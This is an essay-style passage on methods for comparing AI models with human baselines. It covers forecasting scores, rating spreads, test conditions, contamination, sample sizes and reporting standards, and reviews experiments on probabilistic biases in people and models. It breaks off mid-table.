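Here the variance is 0.06, which equals the difference between 0.22 and 0.16. If a model gives the event a probability of 0.57, its score is about 0.185. That beats the average individual score of 0.22, loses to the crowd's 0.16, and beats only one of the three people. A study could report any of these results as a comparison with "humans".

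It is reasonable to compare an AI system with a crowd's average if an organisation would otherwise poll a crowd, but this compares one forecaster with many. Averaging several answers from the model only partly corrects the imbalance, because the gain from averaging depends on how much the answers differ, and repeated answers from one model are likely to share many of the same errors. The choice of human baseline matters most when scores are close, and researchers have disputed the one used on ForecastBench, an ongoing test of AI forecasters.

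### Keeping the spread of human answers

When a question has no agreed answer, averaging people's answers can hide what they think. Suppose five people rate a remark 10 out of 100 for irony and five rate it 90. A model that always answers 50 matches the human average but is 40 points away from every person's rating.

The ratings that Ying and colleagues collected on nine AI tests show how common such disagreement is. They drew 30 items at random from each test and collected 2,685 responses from 117 people, whom they recruited through the research website Prolific and paid $15 an hour. Participants gave ratings from 0 to 100, but each item had a single official answer, so the researchers had to convert the ratings into choices to compare them. On yes-or-no items, a rating agreed with the official answer if it fell on the same side of 50. On most items with several options, the researchers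 counted the option a participant rated highest as that person's choice.

| What people judged | Agreement with the official answer | Expected from guessing | Average responses per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple ethical questions | 88% | 33–50% | 10 |
| Characters' beliefs and actions | 82% | 50% | 9.5 |
| Dark humour | 73% | 50% | 22 |
| Irony | 73% | 50% | 9 |
| Worlds with unusual rules | 73% | 50% | 7 |
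| Moral permissibility | 72% | 50% | 11 |
| Everyday social situations | 68% | 33% | 6 |
| Ambiguous social stories | 53% | 25% | 4 |
| Supportive remarks | 45% | 33% | 11 |

Ying and colleagues describe the 45% for supportive remarks as below chance, because they set chance at 50%. But they sorted the ratings into three categories (unsupportive, neutral and supportive), so guessing would agree with the official answer only about a third of the time.

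Agreement can be low because the official answer is wrong, because people read the question differently, or because they understand it the same way and still disagree. On one irony item, "Life is good. Maybe you should try getting one," ratings clustered at both ends of the scale. On some items, people who reported high confidence split the same way, so it would be wrong to read an average near the middle as doubt.

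Comparing whole spreads, as Ying and colleagues recommend, requires about as many answers from the model as from people. One measure, the Wasserstein distance, is the average distance ratings would have to move to turn one spread into the other. The model that always answers 50 is 40 points away from the group split between 10 and 90, while a model that splits its answers evenly between 10 and 90 is zero points away. The same issue arises with the numbers people attach to words such as "likely". Describing a spread takes more participants than estimating an average, and four responses per item, as for the ambiguous stories, are too few to describe a spread reliably.

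### Time, tools and the form of the answer

A test can handicap people in ways that have little to do with reasoning. On V\*, a published test that asks about small details in large images, the reported human score is 98.95%. In *HumanVQA*, people scored at most 60.6% on a sample of V\* items, even with only two answers to choose from. *HumanVQA* suggests that some details were too small to see on a screen that showed each image at a fixed size. It recommends letting people zoom in on such images, or stating that the display limited their score.

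People also tire, as *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* points out, whereas an algorithm can repeat the same task many times without fatigue. A person's score on the last of 200 questions may reflect boredom as much as ability. Shorter sessions reduce the problem. Better pay may also help, though Tversky and Kahneman found that payment did not reduce anchoring.

The form of the answer can affect a comparison as much as the time allowed. Suppose a person and a model both correctly believe that an event has a 70% chance. The model reports 0.7 and has an expected Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. If the person may answer only "yes" or "no", and the researcher scores "yes" as 1, the person's expected score is 0.30. The model appears to forecast better, even though both hold the same belief.

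Even comparisons between models can change with the test's format. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a test of practical virology knowledge that OpenAI gave to two of its models, o1 and o3. Both scored 59% when they had to choose one correct answer. When the test's makers required them to identify every correct answer, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%, an improvement that the easier format did not show.

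For AI models, the closest equivalent of a time limit is often a limit on how much they can compute before answering. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, discuss an experimental model that can repeat an internal processing step. Researchers gave it a sentence about someone making lamps by putting glow sticks in jars, who had to get larger jars because something was too big. After a few repetitions the model favoured "jars" as the thing that was too big, but after more it correctly favoured "glow sticks". A researcher who allowed only a few repetitions would have concluded that the model could not understand the sentence.

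There is no natural way to equate a person's minutes with a model's computation. A comparison meant to decide who should do a job should give each side the time and tools it would have at work, including web search if both would use it. A comparison of reasoning alone should give both sides the same information and let neither look up the answer. Reporting scores at several time and computation limits would show whether the result depends on the limits chosen.

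### Practice before the test

People in psychology experiments usually get instructions and often a few practice questions, but researchers have often given language models the test question with no preparation. Millière and Rathkopf describe a case where this difference reversed the result.

One comparison tested grammar in nested sentences. In "The keys that the guard beside the doors carries are heavy", the verb "are" must agree with "keys", despite the nouns in between. Yair Lakretz and colleagues found in 2022 that people handled difficult sentences like this better than language models did. Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received substantial instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. He added a few worked examples to the models' prompts to give them similar preparation. The models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences more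 deeply nested than those the people had seen.

Matching the practice that people and models get can also mean giving people more help. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage found that far more students solve Bayesian problems when given counts instead of percentages. If a researcher gives a model counts and a reminder of Bayes' rule, but gives people percentages and no reminder, the model's lead may come entirely from the presentation. People and models should get the same examples and hints, unless the study tests what each can do without them.

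### What a failure shows about ability

Lampinen's result illustrates the gap between performance, what a system does on a test, and competence, its underlying ability. Firestone argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that researchers who compare people with machines have neglected this distinction, although psychologists rely on it when they study infants and animals. Babies drop their toys as if they know nothing about gravity, but in a puppet show they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface. They apparently expect unsupported objects to fall, and drop things because they have poor control of their hands.

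Subjects sometimes still fail after such adjustments. Chimpanzees raised around English speakers do not learn to speak, but this might be because of their vocal tracts. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which made it more reasonable to conclude that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

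Firestone recommends "species-fair" comparisons, which allow for the limits of each side, and draws three ways of making them from research on image recognition:

- **Give machines human limits.** Researchers had found that changes to a picture too small for people to see could make a neural network misidentify it. Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues looked for changes that would still fool networks viewing the picture through a simulated retina. The changes that made networks classify a cat as a dog also made it look doglike to people, who often called it a dog after a brief glimpse.
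- **Give people machine limits.** Some networks label patterns of visual noise as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. People would not normally do so, but these networks must choose from a fixed list of labels. Zhou and Firestone made people choose from labels on the same list, and they agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict.
- **Adapt the task to each side.** People can recognise an object from a small piece of a picture until the piece shrinks below a certain size, when their accuracy drops sharply. Networks had seemed to decline gradually. But the researchers had chosen the pieces using tests on people. When Christina Funke and colleagues chose pieces using tests on networks, the networks showed a sharp drop too.

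Firestone also describes a difference that seemed to remain after all three. Junkyung Kim and colleagues trained nine networks to judge whether two shapes were the same or different. All nine did little or no better than chance, though people find the task trivial. Kim and colleagues concluded that networks of this type, in which information flows only forwards, are fundamentally unable to learn such relations. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, later challenged the idea that visual reasoning tasks require feedback connections. A failure by several networks under fair conditions is good evidence about those networks, but much weaker evidence about what every network of their type could learn.

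Millière and Rathkopf apply the distinction to language models. They define competence as a system's capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions, so that the term does not presuppose a humanlike mind. They argue that researchers readily suspect that a model's good score overstates its ability but seldom suspect that a bad score understates it. They use "auxiliary oversight" for assuming that a failure shows a missing ability when something else about the test caused it, and "mechanistic chauvinism" for dismissing a successful method because people use a different one. For example, a general method of addition works on new numbers even if no person adds that way, whereas looking up memorised sums does not.

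Both apply human standards to a model without good reason, which is called anthropocentric bias. Critics could reply that human thought is the only uncontroversial example of reasoning in language, and that models learn from what people write. Millière and Rathkopf accept human abilities as a starting point when looking for reasoning in models, but object to treating them as requirements for any reasoner.

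A related mistake is to judge machines against an inflated picture of people. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, calls this "anthropofabulation", which means defining a mental ability in human terms while exaggerating how well people perform. Sceptics have made this mistake when comparing animals with people. In some studies, children sat on a familiar person's lap while chimpanzees faced strangers from behind a plastic screen, and sceptics overlooked how much this setting helped the children. An AI researcher would make the same mistake by treating a violation of Bayes' rule as proof that a model cannot reason, without checking how people do on the same problem.

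Buckner also applies the idea to the complaint that neural networks need far more examples than people do. Human vision takes in about 10 to 12 images a second, so an infant who plays with a new toy for ten minutes gets 6,000 to 7,200 views of it, and the brain may replay the experience during sleep. Buckner suggests that tens of thousands of examples would be a fairer count than one. That count is probably generous to the networks, since successive views of one toy are much more alike than photographs of thousands of different toys, but I think counting the whole episode as a single example is too generous to people.

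Researchers can misuse the distinction between performance and competence by blaming every failure on the test. To avoid this, they can name the obstacle, predict that removing it will improve the score, and try it, as Lampinen did. They can also look inside the system. Neel Nanda and colleagues did this with a small network that was learning a form of clock arithmetic, and found that it had already developed a general method while memorised answers were still spoiling its results on new problems. However, someone deciding whether to use a system should give most weight to its performance in the conditions of the job, because an ability that appears only with ideal prompts is of little use to a doctor who does not know how to write them.

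### Questions a model may have seen before

A high score can overstate a model's ability if the test questions, or very similar ones, were in its training data. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* notes that this seems to happen often. It also cites the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati's idea of "approximate retrieval", in which a model answers a question it has never seen by working from similar questions it has seen.

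Classic psychology problems are especially likely to appear in a model's training data. Many researchers use the Sally-Anne test, which asks where a character will look for an object that someone moved while she was away, to test whether models understand other minds. Ying and colleagues warn that models have probably been trained on web text containing both the test and its expected answers. The same is probably true of the Linda problem and the mammography problem. A model that correctly answers 7.8% to the mammography problem may have applied Bayes' rule or memorized the number.

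Researchers can change the numbers and the story, but this may make the task harder in an unintended way. Taylor Webb and colleagues found that language models could match or beat the average person at letter puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then scrambled the alphabet. The models did worse, and Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the new puzzles required counting positions in the scrambled alphabet, which the models did badly without a tool for running computer code. People could look back at the alphabet on the page.

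A drop in the score on altered questions is therefore consistent with memorisation but does not prove it. If the score recovers when the model gets a tool for counting, the drop was probably due to counting errors. Forecasting questions offer a cleaner test, because the event has not happened when the model makes its forecast, so the model cannot have memorised the outcome.

### How many questions are enough

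A fair test can still be too small to give an answer. Suppose a model and a human forecaster answer the same questions, and a researcher subtracts one Brier score from the other on each question. The differences vary from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.2. The researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a true average gap of 0.02, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The number of questions needed is:

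n = [(1.96 + 0.84) × 0.2 ÷ 0.02]² = 28² = 784

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Halving the gap to 0.01 would quadruple the number of questions needed, to 3,136.

With only 100 questions, the chance of detecting the gap of 0.02 is about 17%, so the most likely result is "no significant difference" even though one forecaster is better. Even if the two have exactly the same average score on those 100 questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.04 in the model's favour to 0.04 in the person's. To show that they are about equally good, the researcher should decide beforehand how large a gap would matter, and collect enough questions for the whole interval to fall within that limit. For a limit of 0.02, this takes at least 385 questions, even if the observed difference is zero.

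These figures assume that the questions are independent. Ten questions about one election provide less information than ten about unrelated events, because a single surprise in the election can decide all ten answers. The number of people also matters. Asking five people 784 questions gives a precise estimate of how those five perform, but little information about forecasters in general.

### What developers should report

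Readers cannot judge any of these choices unless researchers disclose them. Of the 49 reports with a human baseline in *HumanVQA*'s audit, 28 did not say how many people took part. For chemistry and biology tests, STREAM sets a minimum and a fuller standard for each thing a developer should report about a human baseline:

| Item | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | How many there were, and their qualifications | How the researchers recruited them, and any likely bias in the sample |
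| Results | Suitable summary figures, such as the average score | The uncertainty in those figures, why the developer chose them, and any important differences between the human and AI tests |
| Conditions | Time allowed and resources available, such as internet access | How the researchers motivated participants, time spent on a typical question, and any problems during the test |
| No human baseline | Why there is none, and another way to interpret the model's score | Details supporting the reason, and the strengths and weaknesses of the alternative |

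STREAM also says that researchers should ideally calculate in advance how many participants they need. In its invented example, 15 experts average 62%, with a 95% confidence interval from 51.7% to 72.3%. A model that scored 70% would be 8 points above the average but still inside that interval. STREAM warns that comparing a new model only with earlier ones can create a "ratcheting" effect, in which each model looks like a small step up from the last even as the models become dangerously capable.

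STREAM grades how well a study is reported, so a developer could earn full credit by describing a poor study honestly. But missing details can change how a result looks. Reed and colleagues applied the standard to three company reports published in spring 2025, before it existed. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model with earlier Gemini models but not with people. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, Gemini scored higher on three of the six tests and was plausibly level on the other three. On the virology test, however, the experts took a harder version that required them to find every correct answer, while Gemini had to pick only one.

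## Experiments on well-known human errors about probability

When researchers first tested language models on problems that people often get wrong, the models made many of the same mistakes. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) used 150 short puzzles, many with a tempting wrong answer. In one, the bats in a cave double in number every day and fill it in 60 days, and the question is how long they take to fill half of it. The tempting answer is 30 days, but the right one is 59. Early models often gave the tempting answer to such puzzles. ChatGPT did far better and, unlike the earlier models, worked through the problems in writing.

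Early models also committed the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of rating "A and B" as more likely than A alone. *Meaningless is better* (2024) describes a test by Suri and colleagues, who rewrote the Linda problem because models had probably seen the original in training. In their version, a woman with long hair and a colourful coat sits reading in the corner of a café, and the question is whether she is more likely to be an artist or an artist who likes to read. People did better than GPT-3.5 on this problem.

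These results are out of date because newer models make fewer such errors, though the improvement depends on the model and on how familiar the problem is.

### GPT-5 and the 2020 election

*Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison between humans and AI on the conjunction fallacy. Its human data came from an earlier study by Huang and colleagues, who questioned Americans shortly before the 2020 presidential election. Each participant used a slider from 0 to 100 to give 78 probabilities that Joe Biden or Donald Trump would win particular states. Some questions concerned one state, while others joined two results with "and", "or" or "given that". One group judged Ohio, Missouri and Michigan, and another judged Georgia, Montana and Nevada.

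Imannezhad and colleagues ran GPT-5 once for each of 553 of these participants, telling it to answer as someone of that person's age, gender, education and home state. The model got the same instructions as the participants, which included giving first impressions and answering as if nobody knew the result. It could see only its seven most recent answers, a rough imitation of human short-term memory.

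The researchers counted an error whenever "A and B" got a higher probability than A or than B, and a double error when it got a higher probability than both. They applied the matching test to "A or B", which can't be less likely than either part. They also checked whether probabilities that should sum to one did so.

| Measure | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| "And" judgements with an error | 58.5% | 18.8% |
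| Share of those that were double errors | 37.0% | 0.5% |
| "Or" judgements with an error | 57.5% | 18.7% |
| Share of those that were double errors | 39.9% | 0.5% |
| Average gap from 1 for the two candidates' chances in one state | 0.248 | 0.00004 |
| Average gap from 1 for the four possible results in two states | 1.250 | 0.001 |

The last two rows show how far human answers were from adding up to 100%. A typical participant might give Trump a 70% chance of winning Ohio and Biden a 55% chance, for a total of 125%. For the four possible combinations of winners in two states, the probabilities might add up to 225%.

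Random variation could account for part of the difference. Suppose someone believes that A has a 60% chance and "A and B" a 55% chance, but each number they report is typically off by about 10 points. They will rate "A and B" higher about 36% of the time, even though their underlying beliefs are coherent. Fintan Costello, a cognitive scientist, and Paul Watts, a physicist, explain the conjunction fallacy this way. GPT-5's answers varied much less. It also ran at its default setting, which allows a medium amount of reasoning before each answer, so its "first impressions" may have been more considered than people's.

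GPT-5's remaining errors had a different pattern from people's, which less noise alone does not explain. Runs with more "and" errors also had more "or" errors (a correlation of 0.97), while among people the two were almost unrelated (0.03). Imannezhad and colleagues note that an early "quantum" model of judgement, which borrows its mathematics from quantum physics, predicts this combination. In that model, a reasoner considers the likelier event first and then the other. The reasoner may judge the probability of both to be higher than that of the less likely event, but never higher than that of the likelier one, so double errors are impossible. The researchers caution that the high correlation may only reflect how few errors GPT-5 made.

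Access to the 2020 election result could have explained GPT-5's coherence, so the researchers reran 100 of the personas with questions about the 2028 election and unnamed candidates. Error rates fell further, to 12.9% for "and" and 14.7% for "or". In the original test, GPT-5 also put Trump about 10 points ahead in Georgia, which Biden won, so it was not simply reporting the result.

The 553 runs repeatedly tested one model, GPT-5, and the personas' age, gender and education made little measurable difference. The study therefore measures GPT-5's responses to these questions precisely but provides little evidence about other models or subjects.

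### Famous problems and unfamiliar ones

The election questions have no textbook answer for a model to recall, unlike the Linda problem. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter. The paper tests Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers and gives a probability for each, without writing any text. Its maker describes it as a "System One" model, after the psychologists' name for fast, intuitive thinking.

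The researchers gave Jev a well-known conjunction problem and an edited version. In both, it had to say whether a person was more likely to have a certain job, or to have that job and belong to an activist group. Jev answered the original correctly all 500 times but got the edited version wrong all 500 times, with an average confidence of about 95% in those wrong answers.

Memory is the obvious explanation, though the edit may also have made the wrong answer more tempting. The 500 responses mainly show that the model answers the same question the same way, so they don't amount to 500 tests of reasoning. Imperatrice and colleagues therefore collected another 15,000 responses across 30 conjunction problems. Despite its perfect score on the famous problem, Jev broke the rule in 54% of these responses, and its accuracy varied widely with the wording and the order of the answers.

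New wording did not always cause errors. Jev correctly solved nine puzzles with tempting wrong answers every time, including three that the researchers had adapted. It also resisted anchoring better than people do. Before judging a shoplifting case, it read the total from a roll of two dice. A total of 9 instead of 3 raised its average sentence by 0.3 months, compared with 2.5 months in the human experiment that inspired the test.

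Jev's probabilities showed effects that were barely visible in its choices. People tend to prefer a sure outcome when a problem describes gains, and to gamble when it describes the same outcomes as losses. In the original experiment on this framing effect, the share of people choosing the sure option fell from 72% with the gain wording to 22% with the loss wording. For Jev, it fell only from 100% to 97%. But the loss wording raised the probability Jev gave to the gamble by 34 points on the original problem, the same direction as in people, and lowered it by 11 points on an edited one.

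That reversal suggests that famous problems may make a model seem more human-like, as well as better at reasoning, than it is. Discussions of a classic experiment usually report both the correct answer and the answer most people gave, so a model could learn either one from them.

Jev's failures do not show that models that reason at length would fail in the same way. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 did well in Potash's coherence tests, and that success is much harder to attribute to memory than a correct answer to the Linda problem.

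### Bingo cages and base rates

Economists have long used simple games of chance to study how people combine evidence with a base rate. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) tests successive versions of ChatGPT on such games and compares their performance with that of people in laboratory experiments by El-Gamal and Grether and by Holt and Smith.

In El-Gamal and Grether's game, cage A holds four balls marked N and two marked G, and cage B holds three of each. The experimenter picks a cage at random, with a known chance of picking A, and draws six balls from it, returning each one before the next draw. The participant sees the six letters and says which cage they came from.

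Suppose A has a one-in-three chance of being picked, and the draws give four Ns and two Gs. That is exactly the mix in cage A. Such a sample is 1.40 times as likely to come from A as from B, but B was twice as likely to begin with:

odds for A = prior odds × likelihood ratio = 0.5 × 1.40 = 0.70

The probability of A is about 41%, so the best answer is B. Someone who judges by resemblance (the representativeness shortcut) will say A. With five Ns, the odds of A become 0.5 × 2.81 = 1.40, and the best answer is A. Someone who gives too much weight to the base rate will still say B, an error psychologists call conservatism.

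Participants only name a cage, so researchers have to work out from many choices how each person weighs the two kinds of information. In essence, they fit an equation of this form:

log odds of answering A = constant + b × log(prior odds) + c × log(likelihood ratio)

A reasoner who follows Bayes' rule gives equal weight to the base rate (b) and the sample (c), and the constant is zero. If c is larger than b, the reasoner relies too much on the sample, and if b is larger, too much on the base rate. When both weights are small, the choices are closer to random.

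Estimating the weights reveals more about people's reasoning than counting their correct answers, because even a serious error can have little effect on how often they are right. Suppose the chance of picking cage A is one-third, one-half and two-thirds equally often. Someone who always follows Bayes' rule will name the right cage 69.8% of the time. Someone who ignores the base rate completely will name it 66.8% of the time, a difference of only three games in every hundred.

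Bayes' rule predicted people's choices better than any other single rule, but a significant share of people gave too much weight to either the sample or the base rate. GPT-3.5 did worse than people. GPT-4o, released in 2024, did better than people and was almost perfectly Bayesian. The game suits a language model well because it supplies every number the calculation needs, whereas many real judgements have to be made without some of those numbers.

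### Reasoning about causes

People often judge causes without using numbers. Suppose either a burglar or a cat can set off an alarm. When the alarm rings, a burglar becomes more likely. If the owner then learns that a cat was in the house, a burglar becomes less likely again, because the cat may have set off the alarm. Psychologists call this explaining away, and people usually do too little of it. They also tend to treat one cause as evidence for the other before the alarm has rung, even when the two are independent.

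Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, put 11 questions about two causes and one effect to more than 20 models and compared their answers with those of 48 students from an earlier study. The questions were based on stories about weather, the economy and society. These stories described the causes as independent but gave no probabilities, so no particular number was correct. The researchers therefore looked at how the answers changed from one question to the next.

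When people learned that the second cause was present, they lowered their probability for the first by only about 10 points. Most models lowered theirs much more. Most models also treated the two causes as independent, as described in the stories, while people did not. A minority of models made the same error as people.

To describe how each person or model was reasoning, Dettki and colleagues fitted a standard formula for causes that work independently:

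P(effect) = 1 − (1 − b) × (1 − m₁)^C₁ × (1 − m₂)^C₂

C₁ and C₂ are 1 if a cause is present and 0 if absent. The strengths m₁ and m₂ are the chances that each cause produces the effect. The background rate b is the chance that the effect occurs for some reason the story does not mention. Most models behaved as if the stated causes were strong and the background rate was low. Gemini 2.5 Pro nearly treated the stated causes as always sufficient and as the only possible ones. People allowed more for causes that the story left out.

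This difference may explain some of the human "error". Suppose burglars and cats are each present half the time, either one always sets off the alarm, and nothing else can. If the alarm rings and there is no cat, there must be a burglar. If there is a cat, the probability of a burglar is only 50%. Now suppose each sets off the alarm only half the time, and the alarm has a 30% chance of ringing for other reasons. When the alarm rings, the probability of a burglar is 68% without a cat and 56% with one. Weak explaining away can therefore be correct for someone who thinks alarms often ring for reasons nobody mentioned.

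Dettki and colleagues acknowledge that they never told people or models whether to consider unmentioned causes. Their results show that most models follow a stated rule more strictly than people do, but not that the models reason better about causes. Strict rule-following helps in a closed puzzle, but a doctor who treats the causes on a checklist as the only possible ones may miss the real illness. People's tendency to treat the causes as related is harder to defend, because the stories described them as independent.

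On other causal questions, people and models make more similar mistakes. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) tested 142 people and 46 models on everyday causal reasoning. People averaged 71%, and changes in wording that should not have mattered affected both groups. For example, people and the open model Gemma 4 12B both had more trouble when a story placed a painting north of a person than when it used compass directions for distant places such as cities.

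### Knowing a rule without applying it

People may state a principle but still ignore it when making a decision. In the 2026 conference paper *Do Large Language Models Reason About Uncertainty Like Humans?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues found the same in a model reading hurricane forecasts. American forecasters draw a cone around a storm's expected path. The cone widens because the storm's position is harder to predict further into the future, but many people mistakenly think a wider cone means a stronger storm.

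Liu and colleagues built a test called UnReason from two earlier experiments with 300 people in all. In the first part, each participant or model looked at a forecast image and rated, from 1 to 7, how much damage an offshore oil platform would suffer after 24 or 48 hours. They then answered a questionnaire about what the image meant. The researchers ran GPT-4o through the same tasks 200 times with a memory of its earlier answers and 200 times without.

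GPT-4o did better than people on the questionnaire. It agreed with the accurate statements about the cone and rejected the misleading ones, including the claim that storms grow stronger over time. But when it had no memory of earlier answers and the picture showed the standard cone, it made the same mistake as people, rating the damage at the storm's centre about 0.6 points higher at 48 hours than at 24 hours.

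The cone seems to have caused the increase in GPT-4o's ratings. When the researchers showed the same storms as a set of possible tracks instead, its ratings went down over time, as people's did. Higher ratings would be reasonable if the storms were expected to strengthen, but the ratings should then have gone up with the tracks too.

GPT-4o did not share every human bias. People's damage ratings fell steeply with distance from the centre of the storm, as if places near the edge were fairly safe, while GPT-4o's fell less than half as steeply. A short note saying that the cone's width did not represent the storm's strength partly corrected GPT-4o's ratings. The model had the relevant knowledge but did not reliably use it without a reminder.

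The researchers chose GPT-4o because it was the only one of the six models they tried that changed its ratings sensibly with the time, place and type of picture. The main results therefore describe one model that is now more than two years old, but they still show why a questionnaire is a poor substitute for testing decisions.

Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, found a similar gap between solving a problem and judging someone else's solution. They told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet that a man and a woman worked at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The models estimated how likely each was to be the doctor, learned that one of the two had performed surgery, and estimated again. They also estimated how many doctors and nurses perform surgery. The models' answers were about as close to Bayes' rule as those of 294 people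 in an earlier study.

The models almost always said that no nurses perform surgery. If that is true, the person who operated must be the doctor, and the base rate no longer matters. Claude put the probability that the person was the doctor at 100% in all 210 runs where it estimated the surgery figures first. When it estimated them last, its typical answer was 95%, which contradicted the figures it then gave.

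The models then judged someone who had used the same reasoning to conclude that a man was more likely than a woman to be the surgeon. Earlier human participants had called such a person unintelligent and immoral, even though they relied on the same base rates themselves. The models condemned the person more strongly than those participants had. Vitali and Banaji call this "Bayesian hypocrisy". A system that will help people check each other's reasoning needs to be tested on how it judges that reasoning, as well as on how it calculates probabilities.

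### Do shared errors suggest that people are rational?

In informal tests in 2023, GPT-4 made some human-like mistakes about probability. Asked which of two American cities was larger, it was right 53% of the time, but its average confidence was 73%. It avoided the conjunction fallacy on the original Linda problem but committed it on altered versions. When it made up coin tosses, it switched between heads and tails about 61% of the time, much as people do, although a fair coin switches 50% of the time.

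GPT-4 was also slow to revise its estimates. In one test, it was given a series of marbles drawn from a bag that was either two-thirds red or two-thirds green. After ten red and ten green marbles, the two bags are equally likely, regardless of the order of the draws. GPT-4 gave the red bag a probability of 61.5% when most of the red marbles came early, and 35% when most of the green marbles came early.

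GPT-4 was a very capable system that works by calculating probabilities. The argument is that if it makes these errors, people who make them could still be reasoning with probabilities. A bolder version is that the errors may even be signs of good reasoning with limited time and information, because a capable reasoner made them too.

The cautious version relies on an ambiguity about which probabilities GPT-4 calculates. It calculates the probability of the next word, but that does not mean it calculates the probability of drawing from the red bag. Its errors show that a system can use probabilities to produce its answers and still give incoherent ones. This is a fair reply to the claim that the Linda problem proves the brain never uses probability, even in vision or movement, but it does not show that people's judgements about Linda come from sound calculations.

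One objection to the bolder version is that GPT-4 learned from human writing and copied human mistakes. Defenders of the bolder version reply that a model that only copied people would perform about as well as the average internet user, whereas GPT-4 passed exams that most people would fail. But a model can learn expert answers on one subject and common mistakes on another. Textbooks explain the correct answer to the Linda problem, and GPT-4 answered the textbook wording correctly. It failed on versions that textbooks do not cover, as we would expect if it had copied human answers.

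Bayes' rule shows how much the objection weakens the evidence. Suppose GPT-4 had an 80% chance of sharing human errors if those errors are rational, and a 70% chance if they are not, because it could have copied them anyway. Someone who was 50% confident that the errors are rational should then become only 53% confident after learning that GPT-4 shares them. The evidence would be stronger if a system that had never learned from people made the same mistakes.

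If these errors came with being a good reasoner, better reasoners should keep making them, but GPT-5, a newer model, made far fewer conjunction errors than people. A defender of the argument can answer that the errors are rational only when time and computation are scarce, and that newer models have more of both. Jev, which decides quickly and writes no working, did poorly on conjunction problems. This result fits that answer, but it also fits the simpler view that hurried reasoning is worse.

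Some evidence links greater ability with human-like mistakes. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) gave logic problems to 38 models and used a psychological theory to predict which wrong answers people would give. Stronger models tended to have a larger share of wrong answers that matched the predictions, though the correlation was moderate (0.36). Copying could also explain this pattern, because a stronger model should be better at learning human habits from text.

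The results from newer models therefore remove most of the support for the bolder version, though they don't rule it out. Even if an error disappears when a reasoner has more time, the strategy that produced it may not have been the best one for the shorter time. To show that it was, researchers would have to compare it with other strategies that take no more time or computation, and none of these experiments does so.

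## Experiments on gathering and combining evidence

In the bingo-cage game, the experimenter draws the balls and the participant only interprets them. A doctor must also decide what evidence to collect, such as which test to order. In *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) designed a game that scores collecting and interpreting evidence separately, and gave it to people and 28 language models.

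The player sees four buttons, and each press shows red or green. One button shows red 90% of the time, and the other three show red 50%. Before each press, the game hides some buttons at random, so the one the player wants may not be available. After 2 to 15 presses, the player has to name the biased button, and only this answer earns points.

### Finding the biased button

At the start, each button has a 25% chance of being the biased one. Suppose the player presses button A three times and sees red, red and green. The table shows the result of applying Bayes' rule after each press.

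| Colours so far | Chance of them if A is biased | Chance of them if another button is biased | Probability that A is biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 25% |
| Red | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 3 × 0.5) = 37.5% |
| Red, red | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.81 ÷ (0.81 + 3 × 0.25) = 51.9% |
| Red, red, green | 0.081 | 0.125 | 0.081 ÷ (0.081 + 3 × 0.125) = 17.8% |

Each red multiplies the odds that A is the biased button by 1.8, but each green divides them by 5, because the biased button rarely shows green. After two reds and a green, A is less likely to be the biased button than any button the player has never pressed, each of which now has a 27% chance.

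Guiomar and colleagues calculated the best possible strategy by working backwards from the final answer through all 490,314 possible tallies of reds and greens. The strategy turned out to be simple: always press the visible button that is currently most likely to be biased, and name the most likely button at the end. This may look like the habit Wason criticised in his card puzzle, of looking only for examples that fit. It works here because a wrong favourite shows green half the time, and one green counts heavily against it. (In some versions of the game with a weaker bias or fewer hidden buttons, the rule falls slightly short of the best.)

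A player who follows this strategy is right 41.7% of the time in games of 2 presses and 83.4% in games of 15. The average over all lengths is 67.8%, so even perfect play gives the wrong answer in about a third of games.

### Sampling loss and inference loss

A wrong answer can come from collecting poor evidence or from misreading good evidence. To separate the two, the researchers took the colours each player had seen and calculated how often a perfect reasoner would have named the right button from them. They then split the player's shortfall into two parts:

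sampling loss = success of the best strategy − success of a perfect reasoner with the player's evidence

inference loss = success of a perfect reasoner with the player's evidence − the player's actual success

The human players took part in a live, hour-long competition, and 46 of them completed 100 games each. They were right about 61% of the time. A perfect reasoner with the same evidence would have been right 66.5% of the time. People therefore chose their presses almost as well as possible and lost most of their points when choosing the final answer.

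Eight of the models can write out their reasoning at different lengths before they answer, and the researchers tested these at both low effort and high effort (which they call "extended reasoning"). The results for three of the eight show how much its effect varied. Losses are in percentage points, measured from a best score rounded to 68%.

| Player | Sampling loss | Inference loss | Right answers |
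|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.5 | 5.8 | 60.8% |
| GPT-5 Mini, low effort | 7.9 | 11.4 | 48.7% |
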